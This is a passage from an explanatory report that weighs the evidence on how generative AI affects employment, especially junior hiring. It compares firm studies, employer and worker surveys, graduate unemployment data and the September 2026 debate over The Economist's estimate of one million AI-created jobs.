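The result could still reflect a fall in demand for the kinds of work these start-ups do. Technology start-ups lost funding in 2022 and 2023, and they employ many people in exposed jobs. Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis without technology industries, and without California and New York, and the decline remained. The speed of the decline is another reason for caution, because few companies had built much with generative AI by mid-2023. Start-ups can change how they work faster than banks can, but some founders may have cut staff because they or their investors expected AI to help.

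Both this result and Ramp's could be right. Exposed start-ups as a group could have shrunk a little after 2022 while those that spent heavily on AI grew faster than similar firms that started spending later. A comparison by spending would show that faster growth even if a comparison by exposure showed a decline. Gupta and colleagues also found that more start-ups formed in the markets most exposed to AI, and that jobs at these new firms roughly replaced those lost at existing ones, though the mix shifted towards senior staff. Ramp's study follows only companies that already exist when they adopt AI, so it would miss most of that replacement.

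The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study that found a similar result using exposure to AI. Firms with high exposure slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

### Denmark and the rest of Europe

Denmark has some of the best data for checking whether AI use explains the decline in young workers' jobs. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to government records of hours and earnings. The survey covers 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including software development, accounting, customer support and teaching. About 43% of the workplaces encourage staff to use chatbots, and the study counts these as adopters.

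Total hours at these workplaces did not change relative to other workplaces in the two years after ChatGPT's release. The estimates rule out an effect larger than 2% in either direction. They also rule out a change of more than a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of staff. Because that share is about 8%, the limit equals roughly 4% of early-career jobs. The study would have detected a change as large as Ramp's 12% or Harvard's 9%.

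Humlum and Vestergaard do find that early-career employment declined in several of these occupations in Denmark, as it has in America. Across the 11 occupations, the early-career share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Even if every workplace that encouraged AI use had the largest loss the estimates allow, adoption would explain about 0.14 points of that decline (0.43 × 0.33). The rest must have another cause or come from an effect of AI on adopters and non-adopters alike. For example, employers in both groups might have held back on hiring because they expected AI to change the work.

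The study compares workplaces where employers encouraged chatbot use with workplaces where they did nothing to promote it. In the second group, about 40% of workers had used chatbots on the job anyway. Encouragement roughly doubles use, so the study measures the effect of an employer's support on top of what staff do by themselves. The data end in December 2024, before firms had much experience with AI agents that carry out longer tasks on their own.

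Workers' tasks did change. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI initiatives had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Employers who move staff to other tasks have less reason to change how many people they employ.

Humlum and Vestergaard also question whether job advertisements show which firms have adopted a general tool like a chatbot, since any employee can use one without special skills. Their criticism applies to the Harvard measure, although a firm advertising for an integrator is probably planning a more ambitious project than one subscribing to a chatbot. The Danish evidence is also mixed, since Bonin and colleagues found that employment fell at firms that adopted AI.

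Evidence from the European Union is closer to the Danish null result than to either American result. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, used survey and accounting data on more than 12,000 European and American firms. Successful firms are more likely to adopt AI, which would bias a simple comparison between adopters and other firms. The researchers therefore used the adoption rate of similar American firms to predict each European firm's adoption, since a European firm's good year can't affect how many of its American peers use AI.

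They estimate that AI raises output per worker by 4% and find no fall in employment. The productivity gains are concentrated in medium and large firms, whereas the job gains in Ramp's data are at small firms. The method would fail if the industries in which Americans adopt AI early were also doing well in Europe for other reasons. The results cover AI in general, not only generative AI. They also cover only total employment, so a firm that replaced juniors one-for-one with experienced staff would show no change.

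### Freelancers, whom headcount leaves out

A firm can also cut labour by buying less freelance work, without reducing its own staff. Stevens, who co-wrote the June 2026 Ramp study, had examined this in January. He used Ramp's payment records for firms that bought work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022, and tracked their later spending on those marketplaces and on the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

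Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later. In Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, Kharazian argued that freelancers are affected first because clients can drop them without severance pay or a formal process, and their work comes in small, well-defined tasks such as writing a blog post or designing a logo.

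To estimate how much AI replaced freelancers, Stevens grouped firms by the share of their spending that went to freelancers before ChatGPT's release and compared the most dependent firms with the least. Firms in the most dependent group spent an extra three cents on AI for each dollar less they spent on freelancers, while those in the next group spent an extra 30 cents. Stevens describes the three-cent result as a saving of 20 to 25 times, though a dollar divided by three cents is about 33. Because the results for the two groups differ tenfold, neither multiple is a reliable measure of the saving.

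A larger problem is that freelancers' share of a firm's spending can fall just because the firm grows. If a young firm spends $8,000 of its $10,000 a month on freelancers and then grows to spend $40,000 a month, the same freelancers fall from 80% of its spending to 20%, although none has lost work. Firms that rank highest in one quarter are also likely to fall back afterwards. Stevens reports that the most dependent group's freelance spending already differed from the others' in late 2021. His evidence that total spending on the marketplaces began to shrink in 2024 is more convincing on this point, because growth in firms' other spending can't explain that decline.

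If firms did replace freelancers with AI, neither ADP's payroll records nor the June study's headcounts would show it, because freelancers are not on the client's staff. A start-up could stop paying five freelance designers, hire one junior employee to work with AI, and add to the entry-level growth in the June study. But the amounts are small. The fall in the average share is worth about $5,200 for a firm that spends $1 million through Ramp. Stevens does not claim that total employment falls, and notes that firms may also hire people to build and maintain AI systems.

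### The estimates side by side

The table gives average firm size where the studies report it. "No clear change" means that the estimate does not differ significantly from zero.

| Study | Measure of AI use | Average staff | All staff | Junior staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian and colleagues, high-intensity | AI spending per employee | 27 | +10% | +12% |
| Kharazian and colleagues, low-intensity | AI spending per employee | 193 | No clear change | No clear change |
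| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Integrator vacancy | 546 | No single estimate | −8% to −9% |
| Raymond and Dillon | Copilot licence, by review date | 8,284 | No clear change (technical staff) | −40% (hiring of software engineers) |
| Gupta and colleagues | Exposure of tasks | 11 | −8% if fully exposed | Most of the losses |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Employer encourages chatbots | – | No clear change | No clear change |
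| Aldasoro and colleagues | Adoption rate of US peers | – | No fall | – |
| Stevens | Earlier reliance on freelancers | – | Freelance spending falls | – |

No single feature of the studies explains why some find employment gains and others find losses. Firm size fits only some of the results. Juniors gain only at the small firms in Ramp's data that spend heavily on AI, and they lose ground at larger American companies. But the start-ups that Gupta and colleagues studied are smaller still, and those more exposed to AI shrank. The source of the employment data doesn't explain the differences either, because four of the teams used Revelio.

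The findings are more consistent on total employment, which changes little in most of the studies. In the table, the separate estimates for junior staff from researchers outside Ramp are negative or close to zero. At established American companies, the losses come mainly from slower hiring, as in the Stanford payroll data.

Ramp's heavy spenders are the only group in the table with more junior jobs, and selection could account for that. Of the American studies, Raymond and Dillon's deals best with selection. It finds fewer junior hires, but its companies are about 300 times the size of Ramp's heavy spenders. A study of small firms with a similar design, based on something like the renewal dates of their existing software contracts, would be a much better test of Ramp's 12% figure.

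## What employers, workers and household surveys report

The company studies infer AI's effect from records, so each covers only the firms in its data: Ramp's customers, ADP's long-standing clients, or companies that store their code with GitHub. Surveys reach other firms and people without jobs. They can include direct questions about AI, but respondents then have to estimate what would have happened without it, which is hard even for economists with millions of payroll records. A manager who hired eight people last year can only guess whether it would have been ten without AI.

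Government household surveys avoid this difficulty because respondents report only whether they have work or want it. Researchers must then compare groups to look for AI's effect, much as the Stanford economists do.

Most of the employer and worker surveys cover total employment, layoffs or tasks. Only the household figures on recent graduates are directly about people starting their careers, although employers' answers about hiring are also relevant to new workers.

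### Employers' estimates

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, gave the same survey to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% of all the executives, and 89% of the American ones, said that AI had not changed their firm's headcount over the previous three years. To average the answers, the researchers counted a reported change of less than 5% as 2.5% and anything larger as 7.5%. The American answers average out to a fall of 0.09%, or about one job in 1,100.

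That is good evidence against large job losses at existing firms, but it is little evidence about junior jobs. Even the 9% fall in junior staff that Hosseini and Lichtinger found at adopters amounts to less than 4% of all staff, and an executive could easily attribute that to a slow year.

The same executives expect AI to affect employment more over the next three years. On average they think it will cut employment at their firms by 0.7%, and by 1.2% in the United States. British executives forecast a cut of 0.8% in early 2025 and 1.4% around the end of that year. Yotzov and colleagues defend such forecasts by showing that executives predict their own firm's employment growth well a year ahead. That shows executives know their firm's plans, but not that they can tell how much of a change is due to AI.

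A small group of British firms that expected cuts said about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, so much of the effect would fall on jobseekers. American employees, asked the same questions as the executives, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US financial executives at about the same time. The executives reported that AI had almost no effect on employment in 2025. For 2026, those at firms with 500 or more workers expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7%, while those at smaller firms expected it to increase employment by 0.08%. Weighted to match the economy, the answers imply about 502,000 fewer jobs, less than 0.4% of the workforce, with a 95% interval from 262,000 to 741,000. About three quarters of the expected loss is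 in finance and high-skill services. The interval reflects the sample size but not the chance that executives are wrong about their own companies.

The executives also expected the share of staff in routine clerical work, such as data entry, to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, with large firms accounting for most of the decline. They expected growth in technical jobs, such as engineering and data analysis, to come mainly from small firms. When they described the effects in their own words, they mentioned AI replacing office and administrative work twice as often as enhancing it. For computing jobs, they mentioned enhancement more often than replacement. Baslandze and colleagues' job categories don't distinguish workers by seniority or age, so the lost clerical jobs could be entry-level or held by experienced staff.

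The pattern by firm size resembles Ramp's, but the amounts differ greatly. At a firm of 27 people, 0.08% is a fiftieth of a person, whereas Ramp's heavy spenders gained between two and three people. Low spending doesn't obviously explain the difference. The smaller firms' median planned spending on AI for 2026 was $357 per employee, or about $30 a month, close to the $33.67 average at Ramp's high-intensity adopters. The comparison is rough because the survey's figure is planned spending and includes training and hardware.

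Selection could explain the contrast if Ramp's firms were going to expand anyway. Executives may also fail to credit AI with hires that it made possible. If coding tools help a start-up launch a product, and it sells well enough that the company needs three more salespeople, the finance chief will probably attribute those jobs to sales. Kharazian's explanation for the Ramp result depends on this kind of growth, and a survey question about changes "due to AI" is a poor way to detect it.

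### Layoffs and missing hires

The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports layoffs separately from reduced hiring. In August 2026, the bank's economists asked businesses in New York and northern New Jersey what they had done in response to AI over the previous six months. Of the service firms that used AI, 4% had laid people off, up from 1% a year earlier. About 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, 13% had hired more, and just over a third had retrained staff. No manufacturers reported layoffs.

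Nearly four times as many service firms had held back on hiring as had dismissed anyone. This fits the reduced hiring in both the Stanford payroll data and government employment data. The Census Bureau paper *You're (not) Hired* links higher exposure to AI with fewer early-career hires across most sectors, a change that a question about layoffs would miss.

The 15% and the 13% nearly cancel out, but they are shares of firms, not of workers. They also don't distinguish between junior and senior hires, and a firm may well cut junior hires while adding senior ones.

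### Tasks at firms that use AI

The largest employer survey is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which included extra questions on AI between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10% of those asked. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of firms that use AI use it only to augment tasks that employees still do. The share rises to 91% when it includes firms that use AI to augment tasks and also to replace tasks or create new ones. Among firms that have replaced tasks with AI, 71% have replaced only a small number.

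Noahpinion quotes a different breakdown of the Census data, published by the economist Alex Tabarrok. In it, 44% of AI-using firms say AI supplemented or enhanced an employee's work, 10% say it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% say it introduced a task nobody had been doing. The 44% may be lower than the 91% because the two percentages have different bases. If 48% of users reported any effect on tasks, and 91% of those reported augmentation, then 44% of all users would have reported it.

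Smith takes the 11% and 10% figures as a sign that new tasks are probably keeping up with the tasks AI replaces. He acknowledges that the figures count companies, not jobs. They also don't measure working time. A firm may use AI for work that took a clerk a whole week, while the new task it reports is ten minutes of checking the output.

AI that augments one person's job can also replace part of another's. In a 2026 survey by the research group Epoch AI, 20% of respondents said that AI now handles at least one task they used to pass to a coworker or contractor. If a senior accountant uses AI to prepare a spreadsheet that a trainee would once have prepared, her employer could reasonably report that AI augments her work, even though the firm may not have hired a trainee.

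*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports AI-related employment decreases in only 2% of firms. They were more common among firms that used AI in more parts of the business and invested more in it. Intensive use may make both expansion and cuts more likely, which would be consistent with Ramp's finding that heavy spenders grew. In an early 2026 Gallup poll reported by Tom's Hardware, 34% of workers at employers that had adopted AI said their company was expanding, compared with 28% at other employers, while 23% reported staff reductions, compared with 16%. These are workers' impressions of companies that differ in many other ways, so they don't show that AI caused either change.

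### What workers say happened to them

One reason to ask workers about job losses is that employers may be reluctant to admit they replaced people with software. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the polling company YouGov ran for Dixon between 30 July and 4 August. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6% said they had found a job of a kind that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had received a promotion or advancement that they believed was related to AI. Dixon, a sociologist who considers himself an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few reported a loss.

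In a sample of that size, 3% is fewer than 40 people, and the margin of sampling error is about one percentage point either way. Three percent of the roughly 160 million Americans in work would be almost five million people, whereas companies have attributed only about 200,000 layoffs to AI since mid-2023. Companies surely leave some cases out, but some workers have probably blamed AI for a job they lost for another reason, and a few careless answers can noticeably inflate such a small percentage.

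The survey covered only people with jobs, so it leaves out those who lost one to AI and are still looking. Including them would probably make little difference. With unemployment at 4.1%, even if a quarter of the unemployed had lost their last job to AI, the overall share would rise only from 3% to about 4%. The more serious omission is AI's effect on beginners. A graduate who applies for 200 office jobs and ends up working in a café has not lost a job to AI, and would truthfully answer "no".

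Hartley and colleagues, whose work Noahpinion describes, found that people in jobs more exposed to AI were more afraid of being replaced, but found no link between exposure and actual job loss. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *More optimistic results on AI and job markets* (2026), Hartley adds that people are especially worried when they have seen for themselves that AI can do key parts of their job.

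### Recent graduates' unemployment

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's Current Population Survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree and are no longer studying. This group is defined by age and education, so it is closer to Stanford's young workers than to Ramp's entry-level staff. Unemployment among these graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because many are looking for a first job. Fairlie and Wu therefore compare the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

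Fairlie and Wu find no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in 2026, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young workers without degrees. Official unemployment generally includes only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks, so it could miss graduates who have given up. Fairlie and Wu therefore add people who want a job but aren't searching, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". This raises the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there is still no statistically significant increase in 2026.

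These results make a sudden collapse in graduate employment unlikely, but they are less informative about a gradual decline. The Stanford gap had already reached 15% by July 2025, so some of the earlier summers in the comparison would include much of any AI effect. The survey is also small for this purpose. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 graduates with 8% unemployment, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points either way, and for a comparison of two such summers it would be about 2.4 points.

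According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, unemployment has risen over the past three years among both young graduates and young people without degrees. The institute infers that AI is probably not the cause, since young people without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. That is reasonable, but the Stanford economists also found young workers losing ground in exposed occupations that don't require a degree. If AI has affected both groups, comparing them will understate its effect.

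Fairlie and Wu present their work as descriptive and don't claim to measure AI's effects. Across occupations, they find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to whether the work could be done remotely, which gives some support to the remote-work explanation.

### How unemployment can stay flat while exposed jobs disappear

Flat unemployment among graduates and a 19% gap in the payroll data can both be correct. Suppose that of 1,000 young people who have or want work, 540 have jobs in exposed occupations, 410 have jobs in other occupations and 50 are unemployed, a rate of 5%. If employment then changed as it did in the Stanford panel, falling by 11% in the exposed occupations and growing by 10% in the others, the exposed occupations would lose 59 jobs and the others would gain 41. Total employment would fall by only 18.

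The unemployment rate depends on what those 18 people do next. If all of them look for work, it rises to 6.8%. If they find work at firms outside the ADP panel, it stays at 5%. If they stop looking, it is 5.1%, because they no longer count in the labour force. Fairlie and Wu's wider measure would then include them if they still wanted a job, but not if they had gone to graduate school, since the study excludes students.

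Part-time work has a similar effect. The Current Population Survey counts people as employed if they did at least an hour of paid work in the reference week, while the Stanford sample includes only full-time employees. A graduate who works ten hours a week in a shop while applying for programming jobs therefore counts as employed in the survey but doesn't appear in the Stanford sample.

SIEPR reports that unemployment is rising among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no faster than among those in the least exposed. Such comparisons usually assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so they can miss people trying to enter an exposed occupation for the first time. Someone who has never worked has no last occupation, and a computing graduate whose only job was waiting tables counts as a waiter.

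The Economic Policy Institute also notes that 85% of young graduates work in occupations with strong employment growth in recent years. But an occupation can grow while employment among its youngest workers falls, as happened in software development in the payroll data. It would be more useful to know whether graduates still enter the occupations their degrees used to lead to. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) study this in *Graduating Into Disruption*. They score each college major by the AI exposure of the jobs its graduates used to take, then examine how graduates' occupations changed around the time large language models came into wide use. Such data would show a shift from programming into shop work even if every graduate had a job.

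## Counts of jobs across the economy and the September 2026 argument

Surveys and company studies look for AI's effect among people who use it, but much of the hiring that The Economist credited to AI in September 2026 was at contractors that build data centres and companies that make AI. An electrical contractor may double its staff because other companies buy chatbot subscriptions, even if it never buys one itself. The magazine's estimate of around one million new American jobs therefore mostly concerns different employers from those in the Ramp study.

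### Where the million comes from

The article contains five figures that could go into such an estimate.

| Figure | Source | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | The Economist | Jobs in five industries tied to data centres, above the trend in construction and manufacturing | Since 2023 |
| 730,000 | The Economist | Engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists, above the trend in professional jobs | Since 2022 |
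| 640,000 | LinkedIn | New AI-specific jobs | 2023 to 2025 |
| Nearly 500,000 | LinkedIn | New data-centre jobs | 2023 to 2025 |
| About 1 million | Gad Levanon, Burning Glass Institute | Existing jobs that depend on AI, roughly 1% of professional jobs | Current total |

The 320,000 and the 730,000 add up to 1.05 million, which is probably how The Economist reached its estimate, although the article does not show the sum. The figures from LinkedIn and Levanon support that total but should not be added to it, because they count many of the same people in other ways. For example, a software developer at an AI start-up would be counted in the 730,000, in Levanon's million and quite possibly in LinkedIn's 640,000.

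Levanon's figures aren't an independent check on LinkedIn's either, since his database of career histories comes mostly from LinkedIn. Both also depend on how people describe their jobs, so a company that renames its head of data "head of AI" adds an AI job to the count without hiring anyone. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* (2026) says that jobs emerging from new technologies can be hard to capture in standard statistics. That is a good reason to look at online profiles, but the job titles on them give only a rough idea of how many such jobs exist.

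Levanon's percentage is also hard to reconcile with his total. If a million jobs are 1% of professional jobs, there must be about 100 million professional jobs, in a country where about 164 million people work. In November his institute put white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, and 1% of that is about 320,000. The definitions evidently differ, and "roughly 1%" may be rounded. The Economist describes the research as preliminary.

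### What "above trend" means

Both of The Economist's own figures are the difference between a group's actual employment and what it would have been if the group had grown as fast as a wider one. Neither is a count of people hired because of AI. Anything that slows the wider group's growth, including job losses caused by AI, raises the estimate.

For the technical professions, the wider group is all professional employment. A country might have 40 million professional jobs, of which 10 million are technical. If technical employment grows by 10% and professional employment by 6%, there are 400,000 more technical jobs than the trend implies. If AI then reduces hiring in the other professions, so that professional employment grows by only 4%, technical jobs are 600,000 above trend. The country has 800,000 fewer professional jobs than in the first case, but the number of jobs "created by AI"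 is 200,000 higher.

The choice of trend also matters because technical jobs might normally grow faster than other professional work, as the economy keeps buying more software. If they grow one percentage point a year faster, a group of 10 million would gain roughly 350,000 more jobs over three and a half years than it would at the growth rate of other professional work, even without AI. Comparing the technical professions with their own earlier growth would remove this difference, but might introduce another error because technology companies hired unusually fast in 2021 and 2022.

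The same applies to the data-centre industries, which *One Million Jobs, Zero Apocalypse* (Bolt, 2026) lists as electrical work, plumbing and air conditioning, utility construction, commercial building and electrical equipment. If an equipment industry keeps 200,000 workers while manufacturing as a whole shrinks by 4%, it ends up 8,000 jobs above trend without adding any. Some workers also move between the two groups. An electrician who leaves a housebuilder for a data-centre contractor adds a job to one side of the comparison and takes one from the other, while the national total stays the same. The Economist reports that workers are scarce, which makes such moves likely.

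There is good evidence that the demand is real. The Economist cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that data-centre vacancies more than doubled in two years while job advertisements overall fell. In the year to June, average hourly earnings rose by more than 13% in electrical-equipment manufacturing and by nearly 8% at electrical contractors. So AI has very probably created hundreds of thousands of jobs, but the figure of a million depends on attributing every job above trend to AI. The magazine concedes that grid upgrades and other factory building account for some of the 320,000, and that AI did not create all of the 730,000.

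It also describes jobs that come from higher productivity, when AI makes a service cheaper and customers buy more of it. Between 2023 and 2025, employment grew by about 11% among paralegals and 6% among market-research analysts, compared with about 2.5% nationally. Kharazian also attributes the growth at Ramp's heavy spenders to higher productivity. The two trend figures mostly exclude such jobs, so the figure of one million could be too low.

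### The comparison with layoffs

The Economist compares its million jobs with roughly 200,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI since mid-2023. It counts employment above trend as a gain whether or not any employer mentioned AI, but it counts a loss only if a company announced a layoff and gave AI as the reason.

Under the first rule, the losses would be much larger. According to The Economist, employment since January 2023 has fallen about 10% among customer-service workers and about 15% among secretaries and administrative assistants. Customer service employs nearly three million Americans, so its decline alone is almost 300,000 jobs. AI probably did not cause all of these losses, just as it did not cause all of the gains.

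Announced layoffs are an unreliable measure of how many jobs AI is replacing. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or dismiss people to pay for AI that does not do those people's work. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, told CBS in April that the money for jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves. The Economist reports that the firm counted an average of 16,000 AI-related cuts a month in 2026, less than 1% of the 1.7 million people whom American employers dismiss in a typical month.

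For people starting their careers, the more important omission is hiring, where the Stanford economists found most of the young workers' losses. The Economist says the new jobs appear "more than enough to offset weaker hiring in many back-office roles", but it gives no figure for the weaker hiring. Elsewhere in the article, it reports that hiring in professional and business services is about 10% below its 2015–19 average. In an industry that usually hires a million people a month, that would mean 100,000 fewer hires a month, and two months of that would equal the whole layoff count. Fewer hires need not mean fewer jobs, because fewer people may be leaving too, but people looking for their first job would still have fewer openings.

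The article's direct evidence on young people is the unemployment rate for those aged 20 to 24, which is unusually close to the overall rate. That counts against a general collapse in youth employment, but the gap would also narrow if unemployment rose among older workers or if young people stopped looking for work.

### The August jobs report

The Economist opened with that day's official jobs figures. The economy added 162,000 jobs in August, nearly three times the 56,000 economists had expected, according to Fox Business' *Job growth rebounded in August with solid gains* (2026). Upward revisions to June and July helped lift the three-month average gain from 20,000 to 71,000. In Axios' *America's jobs scare recedes* (2026), Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the job site Glassdoor, warned that the data had "swung hard from month to month" and that revisions made the trend difficult to read.

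Little of August's job growth was obviously connected to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported gains of 59,000 at restaurants and bars and 42,000 in local government education, together more than 60% of the total. The education gain largely reversed a fall in July. Manufacturing added 16,000 jobs, some of them in machinery and metal products. The information industry lost 23,000, including 8,000 at companies that provide computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting. These companies run many data centres.

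Zhao was right to be cautious. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised the August figure down to 133,000 and then up to 186,000, according to *The Employment Situation* (2026), published in November. On 24 September the labour economist Guy Berger wrote in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (2026) that the recovery had regained some momentum and that the next jobs report would probably be good. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) then put September's gain at 29,000 and later raised it to 60,000.

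### Smith's post and how others used the figures

Three days after the August report, Noah Smith discussed the national figures and the Ramp study together in his Labor Day post. He used a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation can affect employment by taking over tasks that people used to do, by raising productivity and so increasing demand for other work, and by creating new tasks for people. As an example of new tasks, he says software engineers now write less code themselves and spend more time deciding what AI should write and checking the result.

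His main national evidence is the prime-age employment rate, which he says is close to its record high. He adds on Noahpinion that most other recent shocks, such as tariffs and the war with Iran, should have reduced employment, so it is hard to think of anything that could be hiding large job losses caused by AI. This is a reasonable argument against mass displacement, but prime age conventionally means 25 to 54, so the rate leaves out people aged 22 to 24, who make up most of the group in the Stanford study.

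He says "the evidence is clearer" within companies than across whole industries, and cites the Ramp study, on which he had given the researchers feedback. He calls it interesting that the pattern also holds for entry-level jobs. His description fits the Ramp paper better than the wider research on companies, because the Harvard study found that junior employment fell at companies that adopted AI.

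The Ramp study and The Economist's estimate point in the same direction, but neither confirms the other. The Ramp study compares firms that buy AI at different times, while The Economist's estimate mostly counts jobs at firms that build AI or the infrastructure for it. If the Ramp result were entirely due to selection, the data-centre electricians would still have their jobs. A halt in data-centre investment would not show whether heavy AI use makes a small firm grow.

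Smith also writes that America has about as many translators as in 2022 and that software developers make up a growing share of all employment. Both trends are strong evidence that AI has not already eliminated whole occupations. But they do not show who is being hired, and in the Stanford data employment fell among the youngest developers.

Semafor summarised the discussion that evening more narrowly, writing that the latest figures had "failed to show an AI-driven surge in job losses". It also mentioned a lull in white-collar hiring that some attribute to AI, and a Wall Street Journal story about strong demand for workers without college degrees.

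By the next day, Bolt had turned the estimate into a political argument, writing on the conservative site Townhall that the "panicans" had once again been wrong. He listed the 320,000, the 730,000 and LinkedIn's 640,000 one after another, and a reader who added them would get 1.69 million, well above the million in his headline. He also called engineers, software developers and mathematicians "a new class of professional roles". The Economist had used similar words, but for newer jobs such as heads of AI and the engineers who adapt models for customers.

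Bolt also argued that with unemployment at 4.1%, the job market was too strong for any one group to be in terrible shape. But a low average doesn't rule out high unemployment in some groups. In August, when the overall rate was 4.1%, unemployment was 14.1% among teenagers and 6.0% among Black Americans, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

In the Department of Labor's *Acting Secretary Sonderling statement on August jobs report* (2026), Keith Sonderling attributed the report's gains to President Trump's "economic comeback" and said the administration had passed one million new private-sector jobs. His figure is the change in private payrolls since Trump took office and is unrelated to The Economist's one million, though both circulated in the same week.

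### Doubts about the boom

On the day the August figures came out, Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute called them a solid rebound after a weak June and July, but she was worried about the low rate of hiring. In *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise*, Gould (2026) wrote that people with jobs were "sitting tight" while people entering the workforce and the long-term unemployed could not find work. Her comments describe how total employment can grow while beginners struggle, though they didn't concern AI or The Economist's estimate.

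Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, responded to the celebration of the job market for people without degrees by questioning the quality of the new jobs. He pointed out that over a third of the new jobs in the August report were in low-wage sectors such as food service. Unemployment was still around 4.7% among workers without any college education, compared with 2.7% among graduates. Food service is a poor example of an AI jobs boom, but The Economist's estimate of a million jobs doesn't include it, so his objection applies to the use of the jobs report and not to that estimate.

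*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations. It reported a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in those where people use AI most, but detected no effect on employment. If this is right, job counts could look healthy while AI holds down pay. But only 11 of the occupations qualified as highly exposed, so the paper's separate estimates for service workers and for each wage group must each rest on a few occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the opposite pattern among young workers, with changes mainly in employment rather than pay.

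A CNBC article in mid-September, which 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026) summarised for Chinese readers, discussed the Apollo paper among other subjects. Acemoglu told CNBC there was no convincing evidence yet that AI had significantly affected wages in any industry or group, though he did see growing evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs. David Autor, another economist at MIT, warned that an occupation's exposure to a technology is not enough to predict what will happen to it. Over forty years of computerisation, the number of accounting clerks fell by 32% and their pay rose by 39%, while the number of inventory clerks rose by 175% and their pay fell by 13%. A count of jobs would include the growth in inventory clerks but miss their fall in pay. Autor argued that it matters whether a technology takes over the expert part of a job or makes the job easier to enter.

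### A shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs

In November, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, reported that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). Their figure is larger than The Economist's and in the opposite direction. The researchers wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but that employers never hired them.

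This number also depends on the researchers' projection of the 2005 to 2019 growth trend to the present, which gives about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, compared with an actual 31.9 million. If the underlying annual growth rate had been half a percentage point lower after 2019, because of an ageing population, for example, the expected level after nearly seven years would be about 1.1 million lower and most of the gap would disappear. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

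White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. This comparison is firmer than one that relies on a trend line, though it starts from a high point after the pandemic boom. But more recently, professional and business services, which include much office work, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

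The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs and The Economist's figure of one million can both be right. The technical professions could be growing faster than professional work in general while white-collar employment as a whole falls below its earlier trend. Weak growth in the rest of white-collar work would make the technical professions look better by The Economist's method, as in the example with 40 million professional jobs. But subtracting one figure from the other would not show that AI has caused a net loss of half a million jobs, because the two trends start in different years and cover different groups.

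The Burning Glass researchers also found that in industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. In the economy as a whole, the share had hardly changed. This measure is more relevant to entry-level work than any total, but the share can fall either because employers advertise fewer junior jobs or because they advertise more senior ones. If an industry with 40 junior advertisements out of 100 kept all 40 and added five senior ones, its junior share would fall by about 5%.

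### Goldman's two counts

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the December edition of Goldman Sachs's regular tracker of AI's economic effects. The bank's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. They also estimated that construction employment exposed to data centres had grown since 2022 by 319,000 jobs more than wider construction trends would suggest.

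Goldman's 319,000 and The Economist's 320,000 differ in scope, so their closeness is not clear confirmation. The Economist included equipment manufacturers and started in 2023, while Goldman counted only construction and started in 2022. Goldman's estimate was 212,000 in June and rose by 107,000 in six months, which is surprising because construction as a whole added only about 30,000 jobs from August to October. Some of the increase may have come from earlier months or from a change in Goldman's data. Weaker building elsewhere would also raise the estimate, because it lowers the trend.

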